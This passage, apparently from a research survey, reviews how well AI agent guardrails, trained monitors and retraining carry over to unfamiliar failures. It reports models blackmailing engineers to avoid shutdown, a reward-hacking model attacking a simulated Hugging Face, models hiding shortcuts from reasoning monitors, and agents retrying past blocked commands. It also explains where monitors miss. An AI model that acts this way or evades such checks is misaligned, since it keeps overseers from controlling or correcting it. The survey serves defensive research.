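AIR, the incident-response system built by Xiao and colleagues, adds a rule as soon as something goes wrong and then enforces it. In one of their examples, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts, into an unprotected folder. AIR then works through four steps:

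1. Detection: after each action, AIR selects the detection rules linked to the tool that the agent has just used. The agent's own model judges whether the situation described in the rule has occurred, in this case whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder.
2. Containment: the agent deletes the copy.
3. Recovery: the agent checks that no other sensitive files are exposed, and AIR ends the original task.
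4. Rule writing: the agent writes a guardrail against plans to copy files from system folders into user folders. From then on, AIR checks each new plan against it before the agent acts.

The new guardrail is broader than the incident because it covers every file in the system folders. But it is about copying files, so it might not stop an agent that read the same file and pasted the contents into its report.

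Xiao and colleagues ran three kinds of agent through three rounds of risky tasks to see whether such guardrails reduce later incidents. The agents included an embodied agent, which handles objects in a simulated home, and a computer-use agent, which works in a web browser. Round 1 began with no guardrails, and AIR could add or revise them as incidents occurred.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrails at the end |
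|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Embodied | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Computer-use | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The improvement is striking, but each agent faced the same tasks in every round, so the round 2 guardrails were tested on the tasks whose incidents had produced them. The small number of guardrails is a modest sign of generality, because each had to cover about six of the coding agent's incidents.

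A guardrail that blocked everything would also have scored perfectly. But Xiao and colleagues did test AIR on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, and it flagged none as an incident. Some closely resembled dangerous tasks, such as microwaving a potato rather than a fork. This is reassuring about the detection step, though it doesn't show how many safe plans the new guardrails would block.

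For the main tests, people wrote AIR's detection rules from the benchmarks' own lists of risks. AIR could fail to detect any kind of harm missing from those lists, and so never write a guardrail against it.

### Narrow and abstract rules

Xiao and colleagues also asked a language model to write the detection rules, and some were too narrow or too broad. A rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave would miss other dangerous objects. A rule that a microwave may cause a fire doesn't identify the dangerous action, so it would raise more false alarms. A rule against microwaving metal objects would lie between the two, but writing it requires knowing why the fork was dangerous. Someone who had seen only the incident might blame forks, metal or the microwave itself.

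A single rule can be both too narrow and too broad. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a check that was supposed to block `git reset --hard`, a command that discards unsaved work. It missed the command when other options came before `reset`, and it also blocked a harmless documentation edit that quoted a forbidden command. Like the filters in the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the check used only a command's text.

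Narrow checks can also leave a developer fixing one variation of a problem after another. In the same system, a check for files that should change together went live on 24 September. Out-of-date counts appeared next, and new checks for those followed on 3 October. Then references to old script names appeared, which Hassanzadeh Aliabadi fixed on 9 October. Five days later, two full audits found 38 more outdated statements. Each check stopped the pattern it was written for, but a different form of the problem appeared within one to nine days each time.

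Broad rules fail differently, by eventually being applied to a case where they are wrong. One of the Microsoft team's early rules required agents to always release certain resources after use. A later rule contradicted it by forbidding them to release one kind of shared network connection. The team resolved the conflict by narrowing the first rule, much as AgentGuard narrows rules with its Unless field.

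Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) tested this combination of broad rules and exceptions more systematically in *LiSA*. LiSA improves a guardrail that decides whether to allow or refuse an action, without retraining the model behind it. A stronger model turns the mistakes users report into broad rules, such as that sharing public information is acceptable even for professionals in confidential roles. Where similar cases have opposite correct answers, LiSA adds local rules. For example, it may be fine to mention that a friend attended a public lecture, but not if the event would reveal the friend's fringe views.

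Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use, in which the guardrail received corrections for its mistakes at the end of each day. They then tested it on held-out cases from the same three benchmarks, two about privacy and one about harmful requests to agents. They kept variants of the same scenario together, so no scenario appeared in both the learning and test sets. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of the guardrail's decisions of each kind that were correct with the share of relevant cases it caught. A perfect score is 1.

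| What the guardrail learns from reports | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Individual past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Broad and local rules, with a minimum level of evidence (LiSA) | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules did better than a store of individual cases when the reports were accurate, because each lesson applied to more situations. That advantage disappeared when a fifth of the reports were wrong, because one bad report could become a rule that affected many decisions. LiSA did best throughout. Removing its local rules lowered its score on accurate reports from 0.962 to 0.931.

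LiSA's minimum evidence requirement for broad rules mattered most when reports were unreliable. LiSA calculates a 95% lower confidence bound on each broad rule's accuracy and ignores the rule until that bound reaches 0.55. If s reports support the rule and none contradict it, the bound is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), which is 0.22 after one report, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five. Such a rule therefore needs five supporting reports to take effect. When a fifth of the reports were wrong, removing this requirement lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854.

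Waiting for five reports makes sense for privacy judgements that come up every day. It would be a poor policy for deleted databases, where a developer wants to act after the first incident. It also does little for rare failures, most of which may never produce five reports. For rare and severe failures, the developer has to decide how broadly a rule should apply from what caused the failure, because enough reports will arrive too late or not at all.

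LiSA's simulation also favoured the guardrail by giving it feedback on every mistake it made. Real users are more likely to complain about a refusal that blocks their work than about a leak they never notice, so their reports could make a guardrail steadily more permissive. The experiment flipped labels at random, which doesn't test for this kind of one-sided error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, related to one another or systematically wrong.

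### What held-out tasks leave untested

AgentGuard and LiSA both provide evidence of near transfer, since their test cases came from the same collections as the cases they learned from. Neither held out a whole type of failure. Under one of AgentGuard's rules, the agent should not invent a command when the one it needs isn't supported, and missing commands are among the problems the task designers planted. A real project may well have the same problem, but it will also have problems the designers never thought of.

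Testing automatic improvements to an agent's harness on the tasks used to develop them can be misleading. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes a system that revised a harness using 45 command-line tasks and chose the best version on another 10. The revisions produced clear gains on the tasks used to develop them but no significant gain on 34 held-out tasks, where changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.2.

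Testing on held-out tasks can miss the problem too. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attributes 89% of the average gain from such revisions to overfitting, meaning that the harness had adapted to peculiarities of the benchmark. Some revised harnesses contained ready-made solutions, and the most extreme no longer called the language model. These shortcuts could also raise scores on the held-out tasks, because those tasks followed the same patterns. Both studies measured task success, so their figures don't apply directly to safety rules, but a rule can also overfit to how traps are placed in a benchmark.

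A stronger test would use tasks from a different source. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), for example, revises one harness on a mixture of five benchmarks and also tests it on five others. An equivalent test of AgentGuard would try the same 15 rules with another model, on another code project and on failures that other researchers collected.

Dai and Wang could test the rules on a new type of failure without collecting new data. They could remove every trace that involves, for example, recovery from a failed command, write the rules again from the remaining traces and run them on the recovery tasks. Researchers have tested some detectors of agent misbehaviour on failure types withheld in this way, but none of these experiments did so with learned rules. Xiao and colleagues found that one rule could usually cover a group of similar tasks but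 that a qualitatively different risk usually needed a new rule, which suggests that the rules would do poorly on the withheld failures.

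## Tests of safeguards on kinds of failure they were not built for

In *BELLS* (2024), Dorn, Variengien and colleagues proposed a benchmark to check whether safeguards would catch future failures as well as current ones. Most later experiments have made smaller changes, such as to the format of the agent's log, the model behind the agent or the wording of an attack, and even these often cause a safeguard to fail. In the experiment closest to a direct test, monitors trained on one kind of misbehaviour did not reliably catch others.

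### BELLS and its successors

BELLS was to have three parts. The first would compare safeguards on well-known failures. The second would test them on emerging failures taken from new research, online forums and vulnerability reports. Outside testers would keep some of these tests private so that developers could not train on them. The third would cover newer kinds of system, including agents.

Dorn and colleagues built one test, for the third part. A model played text adventure games 200 times, instructed to behave ethically in half the runs and unethically in the rest. After 80 moves, a simple detector could tell the two groups apart well. But the researchers had chosen the misbehaviour themselves, so the result cannot show whether the detector would notice misbehaviour they had not thought of.

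In their *BELLS* conference slides, Dorn and Variengien (2024) sketched a way to measure whether a safeguard works on kinds of failure it was not built for, by testing it on failures that appeared after its training. According to the OECD's catalogue entry for *BELLS*, the project tested jailbreak detectors on techniques published after each detector's release. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. A developer cannot have trained a detector on a technique that did not yet exist, though a newly published technique may closely resemble an old one.

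*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that specialised detectors, including some commercial products, recognised some known jailbreaks but missed harmful questions asked directly. One product, LLM Guard, caught no direct harmful questions in nine of 11 categories of harm. GPT-4, when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, caught about 87% of both direct and disguised harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones.

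The gap has since narrowed. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems and found that the best specialised products matched the best general models at recognising harmful content, with both catching 93–96%. General models still had the higher median detection rate on three of four jailbreak datasets. However, the benchmark covered only familiar categories of harm and excluded loss of control over AI systems as not applicable to such products. Its results are therefore more useful for choosing a product to handle current failures than for predicting how well it would handle future ones.

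### Leaving out one type of failure

Dai and Wang could test AgentGuard's rules on a new type of failure by withholding every trace of that type. A developer with its own incident records can do the same, without waiting for an unfamiliar failure to appear. It should also test the safeguard on harmless work to measure false alarms, and repeat both tests with each type left out in turn.

A safeguard tested on a type of incident it was not built from needs to be compared both with no safeguard and with a safeguard built from all the types. Suppose an untrained monitor catches 20% of leaks of confidential files. It catches 80% after training on every type of incident, and 35% after training on every type except leaks. Training on the other types then produces 15 of the 60 points of improvement, or a quarter. The false-alarm rates also have to be similar, because a monitor that simply flags more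 of everything would catch more leaks too.

Researchers rarely run this leave-one-type-out test. It requires enough incidents of each type and a new safeguard for every type removed. Outsiders cannot run it on a commercial product, because they do not control what the developer trained it on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) points out that researchers studying malicious prompt detection had not adopted even a related test, which leaves out one dataset at a time. TaskTracker, an earlier detector, was tested on types of attack left out of its training, but its training and test cases came from the same datasets.

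Fomin trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity, using 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. In the standard test, which draws its cases from the same datasets as the training data, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. This fell to 91.2% when Fomin excluded the test cases' entire dataset from training.

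One reason is that the classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any clue to a prompt's origin also revealed whether it was malicious. Several standard remedies, including reweighting the samples and balancing the classes, did not close the gap. A company could easily make the same mistake by training a monitor on incident reports from one product and routine logs from another, because the monitor may learn to tell the products apart.

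A new dataset may still contain familiar attacks, so Fomin's main test is easier than leaving out a type. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, come closer. They collected 3,010 test cases in three categories:

- violations of safety rules or permissions, such as writing insecure code;
- sycophancy and bias, such as changing a correct answer to match a hint;
- specification gaming, such as inventing citations to satisfy a grader.

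Every bad response had an acceptable counterpart for the same task, so a monitor could not succeed by recognising the subject. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on up to 153,581 other examples. Some versions used only one subcategory of misbehaviour, which is harder than leaving one type out because the monitor has less variety to learn from. The improvements were mostly confined to similar misbehaviour and did not carry over reliably to unfamiliar strategies.

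This is the most direct evidence that a trained monitor shouldn't be expected to catch a new type of failure. But it comes from one small model, and most of the cases were answers to questions or pieces of code rather than long agent sessions. The training examples also weren't carefully paired, as the test cases were, which may have let the model learn shortcuts like those Fomin found. A larger model with better training data might do better.

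### Trained guards on unfamiliar agents

A guard model is trained to classify messages or agent logs as safe or unsafe. Developers built most guard models for chatbots, and many do badly on agents. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports tests on ATBench, a collection of 1,000 agent logs, of which 497 are unsafe. Qwen3-Guard caught 0.4% of the unsafe logs and Llama Guard 4 caught 30.9%. Chat guards look for harmful text, so they can miss harm that an agent does through a sequence of ordinary-looking commands.

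Models with broader abilities or training on agent logs caught far more but also raised many false alarms. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Unsafe logs caught | Safe logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 23% |
| AgentDoG 1.0 (4B) | 89% | 61% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) | 80% | 35% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 (4B), also trained to diagnose risks | 76% | 19% |

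Half the logs in ATBench are unsafe, which makes these false-alarm rates look less serious than they would be in use. Suppose 1% of an agent service's sessions are unsafe. In 10,000 sessions, the main AgentDoG 1.5 model would catch about 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and flag about 3,500 of the safe ones, so only about one flag in 45 would be correct. A company could not reasonably stop the agent at every flag, but it might use the flags to choose which sessions to check more closely.

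None of this tests an unfamiliar type of failure. The training data for AgentDoG 1.5 covered 15 sources of risk, 21 failure modes and 11 kinds of harm, and ATBench uses the same three-part classification. The guard was also 80% accurate on logs from the coding agent Codex and 84% accurate on logs from the personal agent OpenClaw, but only after further training on logs in those formats. These figures show that its developers could adapt it to new agents with few resources, but not how well it would have worked without the adaptation.

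The version trained to diagnose risks gives a small reason for optimism about new types of failure. It correctly classified 78% of the logs as safe or unsafe, but identified the right failure mode in fewer than 10% of the unsafe ones. A guard can evidently detect a failure without identifying its type, though a developer would still need to know the type to design a more specific safeguard.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, measured how well guards perform on inputs unlike those they were trained on. They compared guards on agent logs and on two benchmarks that test whether behaviour complies with a given policy. The table gives F1 scores, with 1 as the maximum.

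| Guard | Agent logs (ATBench) | Fixed policies (PolicyGuardBench) | User-defined policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.073 | 0.595 | 0.132 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.071 | 0.876 | 0.720 |
| AgentDoG 1.0 | 0.711 | 0.606 | 0.659 |
| UniGuard | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.749 |

PolicyGuard had the best score on its own benchmark and the worst on ATBench. Its confidence scores on ATBench gave little indication of its errors, differing from its accuracy by an average of 45 percentage points. A company that sent only low-confidence decisions to a human reviewer would therefore miss many of the errors.

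The researchers tried to solve the problem with UniGuard, a small guard trained to treat a safety case the same way whatever form it takes. For the training, they rewrote each of 1,000 cases in several forms, such as a user's request, a conversation and an agent log. UniGuard's scores are much more even, and its confidence on ATBench was off by only 8 points.

However, F1 can make a guard that flags too much look better than it is. A guard that flagged every log in ATBench as unsafe would score 0.664, the same as UniGuard. AgentDoG 1.0 scored 0.711 with the 61% false-alarm rate shown in the earlier table. UniGuard's score on agent logs is therefore weak evidence that it can tell safe from unsafe runs, and interpreting its similar scores across benchmarks requires separate figures for misses and false alarms. Pham and colleagues also do not claim that it would recognise new domains or failure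 modes.

A developer could test whether safeguards transfer between agents in the same way as between kinds of failure, by leaving out one model at a time. *LEMON* (2026) uses this design for monitors that detect hallucinations and jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. It trains a monitor on five language models, tests it on a sixth, and repeats this until each model has been left out. For agents, the equivalent would be to leave out every log from one product, including its tools and harness.

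### Checks on tool calls

A guardrail can check each action before the agent takes it, instead of judging a whole log. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such checks in 580 simulated office tasks, such as booking a meeting or looking up a customer's orders. The first check looks for missing or invalid details in a tool call, the second for a necessary step the agent has skipped, and the third for redundant or irrelevant calls. If a call fails a check, the agent receives an explanation and can try again up to twice. If the last attempt also fails, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person.

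Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the tasks without the checks. With them, it completed 30 of those (19.9%) and failed 2 of the 429 it had previously completed (0.5%). The gain is useful and the apparent harm is very small, but the 0.5% leaves out unnecessary warnings from which the agent recovered, which would still take time and money. The 0.5% is also uncertain, because the automatic judge disagreed with human reviewers in 4 of 60 sampled cases.

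The checks raised the scores of all six models in the study by 2.8 to 7.7 points, so their benefit carried over from one model to another. Safety instructions in the prompt changed the scores of three of the strongest models by less than half a point. The mix of mistakes also varied by model. Skipped steps made up about 57% of failures for GPT-5.2 Pro and less than 40% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A developer that chose its checks from one model's incidents might give too little attention to another model's main weakness.

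Naik and colleagues chose the checks after seeing which failures were common on the benchmark, then tested them on the same benchmark. 80% of the failures remained, so even familiar types are hard to fix. To learn about unfamiliar types, the researchers could design checks from all the failures except skipped steps, then count how many skipped steps those checks prevent. They might well prevent none, because a check on the details of a call has nothing to inspect when the agent never makes the call.

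### Defences built from one example

Results from jailbreak research are more encouraging for variations on a known failure. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing very few of them. They started each defence with as few as one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, which the researchers used to build the defence.

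The best defence was a guard model trained on the imitations. Across three target models, it reduced the number of successful attacks by 99.6% for new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for unfamiliar variants of those strategies. The researchers set the guard's threshold to keep refusals at their previous rate, so it did not achieve this simply by blocking more.

The unfamiliar variants closely resembled the examples. For instance, one strategy hides a harmful request in a code. The examples given to the defence used a Caesar cipher or numerical character codes, and the unfamiliar variant used Morse code. Each defence was tested only on strategies for which it had been given examples. In the terms used for agents, the 93.6% is evidence of near transfer, and the experiment does not measure protection against a new type of failure.

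Automatically written text filters worked well against the original strategies but lost much more of their effect against the variants than the trained guard did. This is consistent with the failures of filters that looked only at an agent's command text. The imitations also greatly improved the trained guard, reducing the success rate of attacks across both sets from 12% without them to about 1.3% with the full number.

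An agent developer could use this method after an incident. The architecture firm could generate hundreds of versions of the bridge deletion, with different folders, commands and requests, and train a monitor on them together with harmless clean-ups. It should test the monitor on versions written by other people and kept out of training, since a model asked to vary an incident may keep changing the same few details. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response suits failures that each do little harm, because it starts only after the first one has happened.

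### Accidents and adversaries

The experiments above test safeguards on fixed sets of cases. Fomin notes that attackers who adapt to a fixed defence do far better than such tests suggest. Accidents differ because no one is adapting to the defence. For example, a confusing folder name may lead an agent to delete the wrong files whether or not the firm has installed a monitor, and the monitor does not make the agent more likely to choose a command that the monitor would miss.

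Suppose a safeguard stops 95% of the cases in which an agent would accidentally delete the wrong folder. An attacker who knows what it misses can still get through every time. A fixed test can therefore give a fair estimate of how well a safeguard prevents accidents, provided that the test cases resemble the agent's real work. Where they don't, a safeguard can fail badly even without an attacker, as PolicyGuard did on agent logs.

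An agent can act like an adversary without intending harm. Suppose a coding agent needs disk space to finish its task, and a guardrail blocks the command it uses to delete old files. If the agent treats the refusal as another technical problem, it may try a script, a different tool or a different folder. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the agent has a 14% chance of succeeding within three attempts and 64% within 20. Error messages can raise these odds by revealing what the guardrail checks.

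This is most likely when the agent cannot finish its task without the blocked action, can keep trying, and has learned in training to overcome obstacles. The rebuilt message-board incident had some of these features, since most of the agents that lacked a necessary key posted despite the rule. An agent that deletes a folder because it misread the name has no obstacle to get around, and an explanation may be enough to correct it.

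Guardrails need to handle a repeated attempt differently from a first mistake. Naik and colleagues' limit of two retries is a sensible precaution, as long as the agent cannot reset the count by switching tools. A developer can also give the agent a permitted way to proceed, such as asking for more disk space. A monitor can count blocked attempts across all of an agent's tools, which may reveal an agent that keeps trying even when nobody has foreseen the failure it is heading towards.

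## Whether retraining a model on observed misbehaviour carries over

Retraining changes the model itself rather than constraining an agent from outside, as guardrails and monitors do, so its effects can carry over to every product that uses the model. Developers already retrain models after seeing them fail, as OpenAI did when it trained one to remember its instructions during long tasks. In Anthropic's experiments, training on close copies of a failure improved behaviour on that failure but not on a broader audit, while training on the reasons for good behaviour improved both. Retraining can also backfire, as it did in one Google training run where a misplaced penalty led a model to take more of its shortcuts without mentioning them.

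### Examples and reasons

After the bridge deletion, a developer could train the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the agent asks before deleting a folder. But like a single incident, these examples fit more than one explanation, so the model might learn to ask only when two folders have similar names.

The developer could instead train the model on the reasons for asking. The firm may be unable to recreate a lost drawing, a folder's last-used date is a poor guide to its value, and answering a question takes the user only a few seconds. The same reasoning applies to overwriting a database or emailing a confidential file, even if neither appears in the training data.

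Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that explanations can change what a model learns from the same examples. They trained models on documents discussing a specification, a description of how a model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

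### Training against blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude models not to do this.

They attribute the problem mainly to a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations without tools. They argue that in a situation this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from the general text it was trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

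The main experiments measured how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate after different kinds of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
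| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is the clearest evidence that reasons matter, because the model behaved well in both sets of examples and the dilemmas were of the same kind. The researchers produced the set that led to the 3% figure by instructing the model to take ethical considerations seriously while it wrote its responses, then removing those instructions before training.

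The advice data differed much more from the test. A user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma and asked for help, and the model had no tools. Yet training on this data gave the same test result as training on 28 times as much data made up of dilemmas similar to those in the test. It also produced the best overall score on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour, where training on the similar dilemmas had brought no improvement.

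Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. With training on ethical advice that skipped this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no added training. The rewriting may have improved more than the answers' reasoning, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of good reasons from that of good answers.

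Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described difficult conversations with users. The benefits of training on constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results.

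Blackmail in 19% of runs would still be unacceptable in a deployed agent, and the audit covers only a limited range of situations. But when a developer responds to an incident by training on close copies of it, the model can do well on the developer's test for that incident and continue to misbehave in related ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on similar dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

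### Rewarding an agent for accepting failure

An agent may also misbehave because it treats every obstacle as something to overcome. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of this problem after Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The analysis focused partly on biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. For example, a model might reason that publishing a malicious package to a software registry doesn't count as attacking the registry.

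Anthropic had already built training exercises that reward an agent for stopping. Each exercise is an ordinary task made impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The agent earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

To test the effect, Anthropic took a version of Claude Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of these and other alignment exercises. It then compared the result with the released model, which came from the same starting point. The test scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 simulated scenarios that were separate from the training exercises. The average was 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version trained with the broader set.

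The extra exercises therefore appear to have lowered the score by about 1.3 points beyond the improvement from the rest of training. This is good evidence of transfer to new tasks, but weaker evidence of transfer to new types of failure, because the exercises and many of the test scenarios both involved an agent held back by a limit. Anthropic also chose scenarios that had elicited biased reasoning from existing models, including Mythos 5, and this choice could make a newly trained version look better by comparison.

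Anthropic had left early versions of the exercises out of the released model, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy. Staff found the version without them more usable, and its slightly worse alignment results were within the normal variation between training runs. That version also had a penalty for unnecessary questions, which could encourage a model to press on when it should ask. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake, though its tests at the time could not measure how much protection it was giving up.

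Biased reasoning had been declining before Anthropic began tracking it closely. Most Claude models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9 on the same test, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Since nobody had been training models to improve this score, the decline can't come from overfitting to the test. It suggests that general improvements in training can reduce a failure the developer has not yet identified.

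The cause is less certain, because many parts of training changed between models. The decline was also uneven, with the average rising from 2.4 for Mythos Preview to about 4 for the later Mythos 5.

An automated classifier flagged milder biased reasoning in about 2.5% of training episodes for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1, although Opus 4.6 scored far worse on the test. A developer that judged its retraining by the rate of misbehaviour during training could therefore have missed the improvement.

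### Cheating that spreads

Misbehaviour learned in training can also carry over to settings far from the training tasks. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that encouraged reward hacking, or earning a reward by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task as intended. It then put the variant in a simulation based on a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

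The model had to find a hidden piece of text, and could only do so by taking over a simulated software system, uploading a malicious dataset to the simulated Hugging Face, stealing an access token and reading a private dataset. Anthropic kept the technical steps simple so that the test would measure the model's willingness more than its skill.

The variant attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. The variant's margin of error, from about 26% to 52%, suggests around 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three.

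The model carried out no unauthorised attacks in Anthropic's simulations before it was trained on flawed tasks, so the training probably caused the later attacks. The trained variant appeared well behaved in tests without an obvious grader to satisfy, so a developer running only such tests could easily have missed the change.

This result makes fixing faulty training tasks a promising way to prevent misbehaviour. A developer that finds an agent exploiting a flaw in one task can add examples of honest behaviour, but it should also look for other tasks that reward the same kind of exploitation. Otherwise the rest of training may keep reinforcing the behaviour the examples are meant to remove. Kutasov and colleagues similarly don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating.

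### Penalties that hide a failure

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

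If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have recorded a modest improvement, and one that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large one, even though the total number of hacks had risen.

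In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway.

An example shows why a penalty can have this effect. Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 0.3 points on average and a shortcut earns 0.9. The developer then adds a penalty of 0.8 points.

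| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning the shortcut | Penalty for taking the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Without a penalty, hiding the shortcut doesn't increase the model's reward. When the penalty depends on the written reasoning, a silent shortcut earns the highest reward, and reinforcement learning tends to make the highest-reward behaviour more common. An honest attempt earns the highest reward only when the penalty applies to the shortcut itself, whether or not the model mentions it. The grader must then detect shortcuts from the model's actions. In this example, if the grader caught only half of the silent shortcuts, they would still earn 0.5 points on average, more than an honest attempt.

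The same thing could happen after an incident if a developer retrained the agent with a penalty for triggering a monitor's alerts. The alerts might stop because the agent had improved or because it had learned to avoid the monitor. To tell these apart, the developer needs evidence not used in training, such as the output of a separate monitor or a direct check of which files the agent changed.

Written reasoning may become less informative even without a misplaced penalty. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly.

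### Why the results differ

In the same December 2026 update, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues at the same company reported training that generalised surprisingly well.

The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on similar dilemmas carried over poorly. Anthropic had applied their better methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, yet later Claude models still broke into real systems. Training that worked against blackmail in a fictional dilemma evidently did not guarantee restraint in a long cybersecurity task.

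Training aimed at a known failure can still work well beyond the original test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each method had to improve several safety benchmarks at once, which may have favoured methods that were not tied to one test. The results are encouraging for known failures in new settings, but they leave open whether such training would work on unfamiliar types of failure.

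Variety in the training data may explain part of the difference. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations, without changing the users' requests. The model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though it never needed the tools. Better explanations, more varied settings and fewer rewards for cheating could all help, and Anthropic's newer models may have benefited from several of these changes at once.

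An experiment could separate them by training copies of one model on equal amounts of data. One copy would be trained on corrected examples of an incident, another on the same examples with reasons added, and a third on the examples in more varied settings. The researchers would repeat the training with some flawed tasks mixed in. They would test every copy on a type of failure left out of training, judging both its actions and its written reasoning. They would also test each copy on legitimate work to detect over-refusal.

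Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common, and this could help explain the results. If good generalisation comes mainly from explanations, the copy trained on reasons should do best on the withheld failures. If rewards for cheating matter more, all the copies exposed to flawed tasks should get worse, however good their explanations were.

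## OpenAI's 2026 incidents and the safeguards that followed

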